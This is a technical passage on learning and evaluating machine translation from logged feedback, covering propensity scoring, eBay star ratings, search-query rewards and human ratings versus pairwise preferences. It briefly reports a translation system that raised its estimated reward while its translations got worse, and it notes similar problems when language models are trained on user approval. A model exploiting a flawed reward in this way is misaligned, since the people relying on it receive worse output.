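The reward estimator behind the best results was a random forest, which averaged the predictions of ten decision trees to estimate sentence-BLEU from the translation system's own features. Its average prediction was within 0.67 BLEU points of the true average on TED and 0.23 on news. But on single sentences it was off by an average of 15 points on TED and 11 on news, several times more than the improvements the researchers were looking for.

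Such an estimator can still help because many of its errors may not matter. If it rates every candidate for a sentence 15 points too high, the error cancels out, just as a baseline does in live learning. Only mistakes about which candidate is better can push the system in the wrong direction. The researchers tested the estimator only on the kind of translation found in the log, which was the old system's first choice, so its accuracy in ranking alternatives is unknown. Later researchers trained estimators on human ratings, where accurate ranking matters even more.

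The researchers also tried to predict a new system's quality from a log, as a company would want to do before replacing its old system. They used 10,000 translations sampled from the starting system to estimate the BLEU score of the reference-tuned system. The table shows the average error over five runs.

| Method | TED talks | News |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighted propensity scoring | +4.00 | −7.78 |
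| Doubly robust, c = 1 | +7.98 | +6.63 |
| Doubly robust, computed c | +6.07 | +0.95 |

On the test sets, the tuned systems were about 2.8 points better than the starting systems. Five of the six errors were larger than this gain. In the sixth case, the standard deviation over the runs was 2.33, so a single run could easily have been wrong by three points. With such errors, a company could not have told whether the new system was better than the old one. Lawrence and colleagues nevertheless concluded that evaluation from sampled logs could be applied to translation.

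Learning could work where evaluation failed, even though both used similar formulas, because learning only needs the direction of improvement. An estimate that is 6 points too high for every version of a system still puts the versions in the right order. Like the earlier simulations, the learning experiments used references, because the researchers chose the step size, batch size and stopping point using BLEU on separate sentences.

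### Can varied sentences replace exploration?

Earlier theory implied that the learning experiments should fail, because John Langford and colleagues had shown in 2008 that counterfactual learning is impossible unless the logging system explores enough. Lawrence and colleagues conjectured that the variety of source sentences substitutes for exploration. A system may translate "Gewitter" as "storm" in one sentence and as "thunderstorm" in another, because the surrounding words differ. The log then contains both words, even though the system never tries two translations of the same sentence. If the translations with "thunderstorm" get better scores, the learner can make that word more likely elsewhere. Researchers had already observed a similar effect in online advertising, where the mix of visitors and web pages leads a system to try different ads.

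Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler cite a formal treatment of this effect, *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017). It studies a greedy learner, which always takes the option it currently estimates to be best, for example one of two treatments for each new patient. The paper proves that such a learner can do about as well as one that explores, if the patients are varied enough. Specifically, each treatment must look best for a sufficiently diverse group of patients, whatever the current estimates are. Bastani and colleagues also cite a test by other researchers in which the greedy approach beat a wide range of exploring algorithms on more than 400 of 524 datasets. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) strengthens the theory, again on the condition that the data are diverse.

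These results offer only limited support for the conjecture. The guarantee covers two options, while a translation system has about 10^94. With more options or less variety, the greedy learner succeeds only with some probability and may otherwise repeat the same mistake forever. The learner in the theorem also updates its estimates after each patient, so its later choices change and provide more information, whereas a translation system that is not updated for a year makes the same choices all year.

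The conjecture is most plausible for systems as small as the ones in the experiment. With 12 weights and 122,000 scores, there are about 10,000 scores per weight, and every sentence provides information about the same weights. A neural network with millions of parameters would have far fewer scores than parameters. Varied sentences also can't help with a word the old system never uses. If the system always translates "Gewitter" as "storm", the log contains no evidence about "thunderstorm", and only the reward estimator could favor it, by generalizing from other words.

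The experiments did not test the conjecture directly, which would have required comparing logs of equal size with more and less varied sentences. The reweighted objective provides some evidence for it, because it improved both systems by 0.7 to 0.9 points without a reward estimator or explicit exploration. The larger gains with the estimator may also have depended on varied sentences, since the estimator learned from the same log.

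Statisticians have found stricter ways to draw comparisons from deterministic logs. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) uses cases near the boundary between two decisions, where a slightly different input would have led the system to choose the other option. Another approach uses logs from periods when different systems were running. Lawrence and colleagues dismissed it for translation because commercial systems rarely changed, but a service that replaces its model every few months could use it.

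### Evaluating language models from old feedback

Developers of language models now face the same problem. They have human judgments of one model's answers and want to predict how people would judge the next model's. Propensity scoring has mostly done badly at this, even though language models can sample their answers. Word probabilities multiply over a text, so small differences between two models compound. If a new model gives each word in an old answer 5% less probability than the old model did, a 20-word answer gets a weight of 0.36 and a 100-word answer gets 0.006.

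Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, tested several methods on 500 prompts with seven ready-made responses each. They treated one small language model as the source of the log and estimated how well mixtures of it and a second model would match the preferred responses. Plain propensity scoring was the least accurate, even with so few possible responses. A variant that ignores the order in which the model lists its responses was the most accurate when the log contained more than two responses per prompt.

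The results were worse with freely written answers. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) compared five versions of a language model system on 4,961 prompts. Propensity scoring put only 38% of the pairs of versions in the right order, or 47% with smoothed weights, while guessing would get 50% right. Even for two identical versions, where every weight should equal 1, the computed weights varied so much that the log was only as informative as one 26% of its size.

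Smoothing fixed the uneven weights but could not add answers missing from the logs. For each new version, the researchers defined a range of typical answers that covered 90% of what it would write. When a version differed meaningfully from the old one, only 19% to 49% of the logged answers fell within its range. Deterministic logs have a more severe form of this problem because they contain no relevant alternatives. Landesberg and Narayan say that log-based evaluation may still work for short outputs and for systems that are nearly identical. A small update to a system that translates product titles could meet both conditions.

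The same study had far more success when it generated new outputs from each version and scored them with an automatic judge. It adjusted the judge's scores to agree with a small set of more expensive labels, and this put 94% of the pairs in the right order. Adding the logged answers with a doubly robust method did not improve the result. The expensive labels came from GPT-5, so the result shows how well a cheap judge can stand in for a better one. Human judgments would probably be noisier. The second part of the doubly controlled objective similarly scores new translations with an estimator.

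*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) used human judgments of older models to estimate how often people would prefer a new model's answers to those of its competitors. The judgments came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. Importance sampling, another name for propensity weighting, was off by 0.41 for GPT-4 and 0.27 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of this error came from the weights, which the researchers had to estimate because the models' true probabilities were unavailable.

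The paper's own method gives an old answer more weight if it is close in meaning to the new model's answers, and uses the human judgments to correct the scores of several small automatic judges. It reduced the errors to between 0.01 and 0.05. It relies on an assumption much like the conjecture about varied sentences, that a judgment of one text is also informative about similar texts. This could be risky for translation because two sentences that differ only by the word "not" may look very similar to a program but have opposite meanings.

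Logs can also mislead when users choose their own system. A reader who likes short summaries may choose a model known for them and then rate it highly, so the model's ratings reflect its users as well as its quality. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) prove that a small experiment can solve this problem if it assigns models at random and the researchers can run every model on the same inputs. The experiment shows how people score different outputs, and the new runs show what each model would have produced. The log isn't needed for a valid comparison, but it can make the estimates more precise.

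In a test on news summaries, when the experiment had only 20 ratings, using a log of 2,000 entries reduced the average loss due to recommending the wrong model from 0.017 to 0.013, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 ratings, the experiment alone did as well as any method that used the log. The researchers constructed these logs from stored summaries and automatic ratings, so the results may not hold for a real service.

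A translation service could run such an experiment by showing sampled translations to a small share of its users. Lawrence and colleagues had already assumed this setup in 2017, but they used the ratings only to reweight the old system's output or to correct an estimator's predictions for that output. The service could instead train an estimator on the ratings and use it to score fresh translations from both systems.

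## Star ratings and search clicks at eBay

In 2018, Kreutzer and colleagues tried learning from real users' logged feedback. eBay, where Kreutzer was an intern, supplied two logs of product titles that its production system had translated from English into Spanish. One contained star ratings, and the other contained the search queries of shoppers who had clicked on a translated title. A new translation system learned nothing useful from the ratings, but the queries improved its word choice.

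### The ratings and their audit

Shoppers on eBay's Spanish site could move the mouse over a title to see the English original. Five stars then appeared with the request to "rate this translation", but eBay didn't explain what the stars meant. The log had about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles. Two thirds of the titles had a single rating, and the researchers averaged the ratings for each of the others. More than half of the titles had an average of five stars.

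To check these ratings, three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again, this time with written instructions. A translation deserved four stars only if it contained all the information in the original, and five only if it was also easy to read and nearly free of errors. One star was for translations with insulting words or errors that could mislead buyers about the product.

The experts hardly agreed. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.12. For example, if chance agreement were 30%, a kappa of 0.12 would mean that they agreed on 38% of the titles. Kappa somewhat understates their agreement, because it treats four stars against five as a full disagreement, just like one star against five.

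The experts' average ratings were also unrelated to the users' ratings. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was −0.05. In a sample of 1,000 titles, chance typically shifts a correlation by about 0.03, so a true correlation as high as 0.1 is unlikely. Careless rating alone is a poor explanation for this result, because random noise weakens a correlation without removing it.

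Three other annotators marked whether they agreed with each of 2,000 user ratings. The majority endorsed 42.3% of them, and the annotators agreed with each other moderately well on this task (kappa 0.45). They tended to accept high ratings and reject low ones, which could simply mean that they considered most of the translations good. The paper calls the sample "balanced". If it had equal numbers of each rating, annotators who accepted every four and five and rejected everything else would have endorsed 40%, close to the actual figure. Their approval of the high ratings is therefore weak evidence that the users had judged the translation.

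The experts were not a reliable standard either. Users gave one star to the translation of "BEAN BUSH THREE COLOURS: YELLOW BERGGOLD, PURPLE KING AND GREEN TOP CROP", and the experts gave it 4.66. The Spanish version mixes up two of the three bean varieties, producing something like "purple and green Top Crop King", so a gardener might reasonably rate it low. The experts also gave 4.33 stars to a translation of a car charger's title that leaves out "Universal 4in1 Dual USB", although their instructions required complete information for four stars.

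### What a star might express

Ratings are reliable if raters agree with each other and with their own earlier ratings, and valid if they measure what they are supposed to measure. Kreutzer and colleagues suspected that the star ratings were neither reliable nor valid. A shopper might have been rating the product, the picture next to the title or the whole purchase, and some ratings might have been malicious. Even a sincere rating could refer to the fluency of the Spanish or to its accuracy. Most of the English titles were strings of keywords written by sellers, so it was often unclear what a good translation would look like. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Translation*, a dissertation that retells the study, Kreutzer (2020) adds that shoppers may not have understood the English.

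If most shoppers were rating the product rather than the translation, more ratings per title would not have helped. The log had only one translation of each title, so the higher ratings for attractive products could not be cancelled out by comparing translations of the same title. A system trained on the log would treat the wording of popular products' titles as good translation.

The researchers had only aggregated ratings, so, as Kreutzer explains, they could not correct for harsh raters or remove careless ones. Facebook's engineers had blamed inconsistent answers on the vague request to "rate" a translation, and eBay used the same wording. Nobody tested whether a clearer question would have helped on eBay, although the low agreement among the instructed experts suggests that instructions alone would not have been enough.

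### Training on the stars

The starting system was a neural network trained on 2.7 million sentence pairs from public sources such as parliamentary debates and film subtitles, but on no product titles. It scored 28.38 BLEU on 1,000 test titles. The researchers then trained it offline on the star ratings with the reweighted and the doubly controlled objectives. They reweighted within batches of 30 titles instead of over the whole log and subtracted the average reward.

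As a control, they shuffled the ratings so that each translation received another translation's rating. For comparison, they ran the same methods on 62,162 titles with hidden references, using sentence-BLEU as the reward. The table gives BLEU on the test titles.

| Method | Stars from eBay users | Scores computed from references |
|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 28.38 | 28.38 |
| Reweighted objective | 28.19 | 30.19 |
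| Reweighted objective, rewards shuffled | 28.19 | 28.20 |
| Doubly controlled objective | 28.41 | 31.11 |

Shuffling keeps the titles, the translations and the overall distribution of ratings, and removes only the connection between each rating and its translation. Real and shuffled stars led to the same BLEU score, so the system had learned nothing useful from that connection.

The simulation shows that the method can learn. With the same step size, computed scores raised BLEU by 1.81 points, and shuffling them removed the gain. The logged translations also differed, however. The simulated log contained the starting system's own translations, while the star ratings were for translations by eBay's production system. Computed scores helped less on French-to-English news, where the reweighted objective did not improve a neural system and the doubly controlled one added only 0.65 points.

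The doubly controlled objective used a convolutional network to estimate rewards from informative short stretches of text in the original title and its translation. On new titles, the network's predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with sentence-BLEU scores but only 0.12 with users' ratings. Most ratings were at the top of the scale and the rest varied widely, and Kreutzer and colleagues found that the network typically predicted values near the average.

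Training with this estimator raised the estimated user reward by 1.49 points, from 53.93 on a 100-point scale. BLEU stayed about the same, but TER rose from 57.58 to 64.25, so the translations needed more editing. The estimator had rated seriously flawed translations far too highly.

Kreutzer tested the estimator by damaging the starting system's translations. Shuffling the words lowered BLEU to 4.87 but reduced the estimated reward by only 0.6 points, less than half of the supposed improvement from training. Leaving the titles in English raised the estimated reward slightly, and deleting the translations still left it at 28.89. The log probably contained few translations this bad, so the network had little chance to learn that users would dislike them. Training language models on user approval later led to similar problems.

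### Using logged translations as references

Because the annotators had mostly accepted the high ratings, the researchers also tried a much simpler method, which they call bandit-to-supervised conversion. They kept only the five-star translations and trained the system on them as if they were human references, without using the ratings again.

They used either ordinary training alone or a mixed objective. The mixed objective adds a second part, called minimum risk training, in which the system samples five translations of a title and a program scores each one against the logged translation with sentence-BLEU. This part maximizes

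R = Σ q(y) Δ(y)

where the sum runs over the five samples, Δ(y) is the score and q(y) is the sample's probability, rescaled so that the five values add up to one.

| Training text | Method | BLEU | TER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system | none | 28.38 | 57.58 |
| All rated titles | ordinary | 31.98 | 51.08 |
| All rated titles | mixed | 34.47 | 47.97 |
| Titles with five stars | mixed | 34.35 | 47.99 |
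| Random subset of the same size | mixed | 34.16 | 48.12 |

Training on the five-star titles raised BLEU by 6 points, but training on the random subset did about as well, and using every title, including those with low ratings, gave the highest score. The three BLEU scores for the mixed method did not differ significantly. About 55% of the titles in the random subset also had five stars, so the filter replaced less than half of the text, and a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. Still, nearly all of the 6 points must have come from the translated titles themselves.

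The production system evidently handled the vocabulary of online shopping much better than the starting system, which could learn it by copying the logged translations. Training on the ratings did not produce this effect, probably because the researchers had subtracted the average rating from each one. Training then makes translations rated above the average more probable and those rated below it less probable. If the ratings are uninformative, these changes roughly cancel out, whereas ordinary training makes every logged translation more probable.

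Logged translations were nearly as useful for training as human ones. With the same mixed objective, training on the 62,162 human references led to 34.79 BLEU. The result doesn't show that eBay could do without human translators, because its production system had probably learned from human translations of similar text, and the researchers used 1,619 translated titles to decide when to stop training the starting system. A company with a production system would also want to improve it, and copying it gives little information about how to do that.

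### Rewarding the shopper's own words

The second log came from eBay's search function. When a shopper typed a Spanish query, eBay translated it into English, searched the English listings and translated the titles of the results into Spanish. If the shopper clicked on a title, the log stored the query and the title, each in both languages.

The researchers removed entries whose query was the same in both languages and entries whose English title contained less than a tenth of the words in the translated query. This left 164,065 entries, about 15% of the original collection but still more than twice the number of titles with star ratings.

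In one example, a shopper searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock). eBay translated "candado" as "lock", found a lock with an alarm, and then translated "lock" in its title as "cerradura", a word more often used for a door lock. The shopper's own word, "candado", would have been better. Kreutzer and colleagues therefore rewarded translated titles that used words from the query. They assumed that shoppers want to find what they search for and are likely to be satisfied with a title in their own words.

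Query recall is the share of the query's words that appear in the translated title, here one out of two. (The formula in the 2018 paper divides by the length of the title, which Kreutzer later corrected to the length of the query.)

Despite the term "click feedback," the reward in this method comes from the query, and the click only selects titles that probably matched what the shopper wanted. The query is more informative than a rating because it contains part of a correct translation, here a better word that the production system had not used in the title. A program can also check any new translation against the query, so the system can try translations without showing them to anyone.

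Using the query only to select training text did not help. The researchers trained the system on the 61,965 titles that contained every word of the query and reached 34.17 BLEU, compared with 34.13 for a random subset of the same size and 34.39 for all the clicked titles. They then used the query to reward individual words. The new objective was

R = Σ Π q(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1}) m(y_t)

The sum again runs over sampled translations, and the product runs over the words of each one. m(y_t) is 1 if the word matches the query and 0 otherwise. The formula was meant to give each word its own weight, but as written, a single word that doesn't match the query makes the whole product zero.

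Either way, the system could get the highest reward by producing only query words. For the bicycle lock, "candado bicicleta" would get a perfect reward, although it omits the alarm. The query reward therefore could not have trained the system by itself. To preserve the rest of the meaning, the researchers combined the word reward with ordinary training on the logged title, which also made the other words more probable. eBay researchers also studied more direct partial feedback, in which people mark good chunks of a translation.

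The rule for a match was deliberately loose because shoppers make spelling mistakes and the system builds words from smaller pieces. Two words matched if they differed by fewer than three letters, or by less than 30% of the word's length if that allowed more. This rule accepts "plasticas" for "plásticas", but it would also match "para" (for) with "caja" (box). The system could therefore receive some rewards for unrelated short words.

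### How much the reward added

The table compares the systems on the 1,000 test titles and gives query recall for 2,000 other clicked titles. All the adapted systems used a mixed objective.

| System | BLEU | TER | Query recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 28.38 | 57.58 | 45.96 |
| eBay's logged translations | not given | not given | 65.33 |
| Trained on human references | 34.79 | 48.56 | 51.89 |
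| Trained on all rated titles | 34.47 | 47.97 | 62.92 |
| Trained on all clicked titles | 34.39 | 47.94 | 63.21 |
| Clicked titles with query reward | 34.52 | 46.91 | 68.12 |

Query recall rose by 22 points (the 2018 paper reports 12, but its figures give 22). Training on the clicked titles without the query reward accounted for 17 of these points, and the reward added the other 5. BLEU improved by 6.01 points with the titles and by another 0.13 with the reward. TER improved by 9.6 points with the titles and by one more with the reward.

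The 0.13-point difference in BLEU is too small to matter. The 2018 paper calls it significant, but Kreutzer's dissertation says it is not. The improvement in recall is more convincing because the system with the query reward exceeded the recall of eBay's own translations by nearly 3 points, which it could not have learned to do by copying them. However, the system was trained to increase recall, so this gain is less impressive than an equal gain on an independent measure. The stable BLEU score and lower TER suggest that the system did not translate the rest of the title worse to increase recall.

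The researchers shuffled the star ratings but not the queries. Training with queries from other searches would have shown how much of the improvement depended on each shopper's own words. Without the query reward, the system still learned from sampled translations that a program compared with the logged title, and this alone had raised BLEU from 31.89 to 34.39. The comparison is therefore between two kinds of reward, only one of which uses the query.

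The human references led to the highest BLEU score but improved recall by only 6 points. A translator and a shopper may choose different correct words for the same thing. A translation scores higher on BLEU if it uses the translator's word, but there is a good case for preferring the shopper's word on a shopping site.

One title, for a drill attachment, shows what the text and the reward each contributed. The starting system translated "drill" as "perforadora" and "attachment" as "adjuntos", a word for email attachments. After training on all the clicked titles, the system used "taladro", the usual word for a drill, but kept "adjuntos". Only the system trained with the query reward also used "accesorio", as the reference did.

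In other examples, training with the reward fixed one word while another remained wrong or got worse. For a set of makeup brushes, the starting system had produced "galletas de maquillaje" (makeup biscuits). The system trained with the reward used the shopper's word for brushes, "brochas", but translated the cosmetic foundation as "fundación" (a charitable foundation). eBay's logged translation had the correct word, "base". For a set of plastic shoe boxes for men and women, the system learned to use "para" ("for") from the query but left out the mention of women.

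These differences come from offline experiments with one language pair. For the systems that learned from sampled translations, each result is an average of only two runs. Nobody asked shoppers or translators to compare the old and new titles, and no shopper saw the new ones. It is unknown whether the query words made products easier to recognize, or whether eBay's production system would have improved with the same training.

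### Feedback in live services

Kreutzer and colleagues planned to use the method to update the production system regularly with batches of user behavior, especially to improve translations of rare and ambiguous terms. The paper reports no such updates. By the time of the dissertation, eBay had disabled the star ratings. Kreutzer wrote that it was not transparent whether or how companies such as eBay and Facebook used their ratings to improve translation. In their 2020 survey, Kreutzer and colleagues said that companies mainly used logs of such feedback for one-off assessments, such as deciding whether to replace a system.

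Patents show that companies had considered going further. eBay's *Automatic machine translation using user feedback* describes a system that makes the translation of a query more or less probable depending on what shoppers do with the search results. In the Facebook patent, Zhang and colleagues describe repeating their comparison between two groups of users after each system update. This design would have avoided a major weakness of eBay's star ratings, because both groups see the same picture and content, so these cannot explain a difference between large groups. Neither patent is evidence that the company used the method.

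Work at AliExpress, a shopping site owned by Alibaba, came closer to live use. In *Exploiting Neural Query Translation into Cross Lingual Information Retrieval*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained a new query translator on translations of search queries from the site's logs. They used a translation for training if at least 15 people had made the search and more than 70% of them had clicked on at least one result.

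Clicks are probably a more valid signal here than stars were on eBay, because a badly translated query brings up the wrong products. The minimum of 15 searchers also removes much of the noise. If half of all searchers click, the share among 15 people typically differs from the true rate by 13 percentage points, while a single person's behavior always differs by 50. But the minimum excludes rare queries, and over 80% of the queries in the log had each been made by fewer than five people. Clicks also depend on how the site ranks its results, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge.

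They reported better search results than with strong existing methods, and described a "positive cycle" in which shoppers' reactions to the improved translations supply the next round of training text, but the experiment used clicks from a single month, October 2018. They said the new text helped by covering more words, so in-domain text may again explain much of the improvement. Like eBay's five-star filter, the method selects successful translations and trains on them in the ordinary way, so it doesn't learn from the failures.

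*The Real Challenge of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 Heidelberg University blog post by Stefan Riezler, describes other signals that do not require users to rate anything. The provider can count a user's edits against a translation and count copying or sharing it unchanged in its favor. Kreutzer says learning from corrections was already more common in software for professional translators.

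Later reports from online shops mostly describe using user behavior to test finished systems. *Machine Translation Impact in E-commerce Multilingual Search* (2023) compared pairs of translation systems in live shops. The better system was ahead by about 5 BLEU points on average and led to large increases in sales for languages in which search depended heavily on translation. *Contrastive Token Learning with Similarity Decay for Repetition Suppression in Machine Translation* (2024) describes a similar test on alibaba.com, where a new model for translating titles and descriptions raised the value of sales on the Arabic site by 2.96%. A company can detect an effect of this size across a very large number of visits, but a single visitor's behavior is very weak evidence of how well a single title was translated.

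## A controlled study of five-point ratings and pairwise preferences

After eBay's star ratings failed to improve a translation system, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler collected their own ratings under controlled conditions for *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. One group of people rated translations from one to five, and another chose the better of two translations. The researchers measured how consistent the answers were, trained models to predict them and used the predictions to improve a translation system.

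Comparisons are often considered easier than ratings. The psychologist Louis Thurstone described the comparison method in 1927, and *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) cites studies in which teachers assessed students' writing more consistently by comparing pieces of work. Researchers who trained systems on human preferences had mostly assumed that comparisons had this advantage.

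### The raters and their task

The raters were university students with fluent or native German and English. Sixteen gave five-point ratings, and 14 others gave pairwise preferences. They judged English translations of German sentences from TED talks. They could see the German original but had no reference translation. The first group's only instruction was to choose a number from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good"). The second group could also answer that they had no preference.

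The translations came from two neural systems, one trained on general text and the other trained further on TED talks. The researchers kept sentences whose reference translation had 20 to 40 words, then chose the 400 for which the two systems' translations differed most in chrF, an automatic quality score, and least in length. The first group rated the 800 translations one at a time, and the second compared the 400 pairs. A quarter of the items appeared twice, in different parts of the questionnaire, to check whether each rater answered consistently.

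### Krippendorff's alpha

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement in the data with the disagreement expected by chance:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

For five-point ratings, D_o is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same translation. D_e is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the data, whichever translations they belong to. If raters always agree, D_o is zero and alpha is 1. If two ratings of the same translation differ as much as two ratings picked at random, alpha is 0. Unlike the kappa used for the eBay experts, alpha gives large disagreements more weight. The squared difference between four stars and five is 1, while between one star and five it is 16.

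Alpha also works for ranks and categories, with a different measure of disagreement for each, and the choice of measure affects the result. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) includes an example where the same data give an alpha of 0.74 if all mismatches count equally and 0.85 with squared differences. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler used squared differences for the ratings and the rank measure for the preferences, so a small gap in alpha between the two tasks means little.

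### Strict and generous raters

Raters sometimes disagree only because they use the scale differently. The table shows invented ratings of four translations by a strict rater and a generous one.

| Translation | Strict rater | Generous rater | Strict, standardized | Generous, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 4 | −0.8 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

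The raters largely agree about which translations are better, but their ratings of the same translation differ by one to three stars. The average squared difference is 4.5 between ratings of the same translation and 4.57 between any two of the eight ratings, so alpha is only 0.02.

Standardizing subtracts each rater's own mean (2 and 4) and divides by that rater's standard deviation (1.22 and 0.71). The two averages become 0.27 and 2.29, and alpha rises to 0.88. (The formula in Kreutzer's dissertation leaves out the division, although the text describes full standardization. Subtracting the mean alone would give 0.78.)

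Standardizing the real raters' ratings raised alpha only from 0.231 to 0.282, so most of their disagreement was about the translations rather than how to use the scale.

### How well the raters agreed

The table gives alpha between raters, and the average alpha between each rater's first and second answers to repeated items.

| Feedback | Between raters | Within raters |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 0.231 | 0.401 |
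| Ratings, standardized | 0.282 | 0.401 |
| Standardized, 8 most consistent raters | 0.506 | 0.553 |
| Standardized, without the most disputed translations | 0.324 | 0.385 |
| Preferences | 0.239 | 0.509 |
| Preferences, 5 most consistent raters | 0.391 | 0.726 |
| Preferences, without the most disputed pairs | 0.352 | 0.572 |

All these values for agreement between raters are low. Social scientists usually want an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between about 0.67 and 0.8. But Kreutzer notes that these values are typical for machine translation.

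Without any filtering, raters agreed with one another about as well on five-point ratings as on pairwise preferences. The only significant difference was between raw and standardized ratings. Raters who gave preferences repeated their own answers more consistently (0.509) than those who gave five-point ratings (0.401), but with so few raters this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16).

The higher values come from dropping people who often contradicted themselves. The researchers required a minimum alpha within each rater of 0.49 for ratings and 0.66 for preferences, which left 8 of the 16 people giving ratings and 5 of the 14 giving preferences. In their 2020 survey, Kreutzer and colleagues cite the resulting values, 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for preferences, as evidence that comparing translations is not easier than rating them. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion because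 the two groups had different cut-offs and one had only five people left. When the researchers instead removed the items that raters disagreed about most, which is bound to raise agreement, preferences came out slightly ahead, 0.352 to 0.324.

Kreutzer later tried to make the tasks more comparable by turning the ratings into preferences, counting whichever translation in a pair a person had given more stars as the one they preferred. Agreement between raters was then 0.257, slightly above the 0.239 for direct preferences, but agreement within raters was only 0.280, far below the 0.509 for direct preferences. So people who saw both translations together were more consistent with themselves about which was better than people who rated them separately.

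### Omissions and near ties

The raters scored how easy their task was from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy). The average was 5.7 for pairwise preferences and 4.8 for five-point ratings. Raters who graded single translations found it hard to weigh different kinds of errors and to grade long sentences with few but essential mistakes. Those who compared translations had trouble when the two were similar or similarly bad.

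Raters disagreed little about obvious mistakes. They gave similar scores to a translation that turned a registered defibrillator, or AED, into "the abalone aed". They disagreed more about omissions. The translation "Find out how you would survive" is good English and renders the first sentence of its source correctly, but it leaves out a second sentence, about players who kept habits they had learned in a game. Some raters apparently judged only the translated part, while others marked it down for the omission.

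Raters notice an omission more easily when they compare two translations. For another talk, the general system produced only "I have a plan for it", while the TED system also translated the following sentence. Kreutzer found that raters favored the complete version much more clearly when they saw the two side by side.

In other pairs, the two translations differed very little. One said that pension plans "offered the people something between two to 59 different funds" and the other that they "offered people anything between two to 59 different funds". Raters split almost evenly, and few said they had no preference. The researchers had selected pairs with large differences in automatic scores, so a service that compared two random translations from one system would probably have even more near ties.

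### Predicting the ratings

Even a large group of paid raters can judge only a tiny fraction of the translations that a system tries during training. The researchers therefore trained a reward estimator, as in the eBay study. The estimator's first layers process the source sentence and its translation forward and backward, and later layers pick out informative stretches of 2 to 15 word pieces.

To learn from ratings, the estimator minimized the mean squared error,

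L = (1/n) Σ (r_i − r̂_i)²

where r_i is the human reward for translation i and r̂_i is the estimate. The researchers standardized each person's ratings, averaged them for each translation and rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1. If the raters' average for "heavy storm over the capital" is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.7, this translation adds 0.04 to the sum.

Preferences don't supply a number for each translation. The usual solution is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it assumes that every item has a hidden strength, and that people's choices reflect these strengths with some noise. The probability that a rater prefers translation 1 to translation 2 is

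P = exp(r̂₁) / (exp(r̂₁) + exp(r̂₂))

Suppose 10 of the 14 raters prefer "heavy thunderstorm over the capital" and 4 prefer "heavy storm over the capital". The estimator currently gives the two translations rewards of 0.8 and 0.5, so P is 0.57, while the observed share is 10/14, or 0.71. The loss for this pair is

L = −(0.71 log 0.57 + 0.29 log 0.43) = 0.64

Training raises the first reward and lowers the second. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.60 when the rewards differ by log(10/4), about 0.92, because the predicted probability is then also 0.71.

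The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards. Rewards of 5.8 and 5.5 would give the same loss as 0.8 and 0.5, so a preference doesn't show whether both translations are good or both are bad. The scale of the rewards can also cause problems in training. *Remedy* (2025), a program that evaluates translations, was trained with this kind of loss on pairs made from human ratings, and its rewards kept growing until a term was added to restrain them.

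The information in "no preference" answers is mostly lost. According to the formula in Kreutzer's dissertation, each translation's share is the number of raters who preferred it divided by the total number of raters. If all 14 raters saw no difference, both shares would be zero and the pair would have no effect on training, even though the raters had given good evidence that the two translations should receive equal rewards.

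### Accuracy of the estimators

A network this large could easily memorize 800 translations. To prevent this, the researchers added training examples that needed no human judgment. They took 10,000 sentences of general text that already had references, had the general system produce nine translations of each, and scored all 90,000 with sentence-BLEU. During training, they drew 80% of the examples from this automatic set and 20% from the human one, so the estimator saw each human-rated translation about 28 times as often as each automatically scored one.

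The researchers then tested the estimators on 1,314 other TED translations by comparing the estimated rewards with TER. A lower TER is better, so a good estimator's rewards should have a strongly negative rank correlation with TER.

| Source of the feedback on the 800 translations | Trained on ratings or scores | Trained on preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BLEU | −0.257 | −0.131 |
| Human raters | −0.219 | −0.131 |
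| Most consistent human raters | −0.234 | −0.126 |

The estimators trained on ratings were better, but neither kind was accurate. If the scores were normally distributed, an estimator with a correlation of −0.219 would pick the better of two random translations about 57% of the time, and one with a correlation of −0.131 about 54%. The test also doesn't measure how well the estimators predicted human judgments, because TER depends on one reference translation and the researchers did not compare the estimates with human ratings held back from training.

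The experiment puts the preference estimator at a disadvantage. The estimator is trained only on comparisons between translations of the same sentence, but the 1,314 test translations presumably belong to many different sentences. It could order the candidates for each sentence perfectly and still have a weak correlation across sentences, because its training doesn't make rewards comparable between sentences. An estimator trained on ratings also learns which sentences are hard to translate, and this alone improves its correlation.

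The other disadvantage comes from how the researchers simulated preferences, which was to put the two sentence-BLEU scores into the Bradley-Terry formula. Scores between 0 and 1 are so close together that the formula gives a perfect translation only a 73% chance of beating a worthless one, and a translation with a score of 0.5 a 55% chance of beating one with 0.3. For the second pair, predicting the wrong order (45% instead of 55%) would raise the loss by only 3%. If the automatic set used the same formula, as seems likely, most of the preference estimator's training examples contained a very weak signal.

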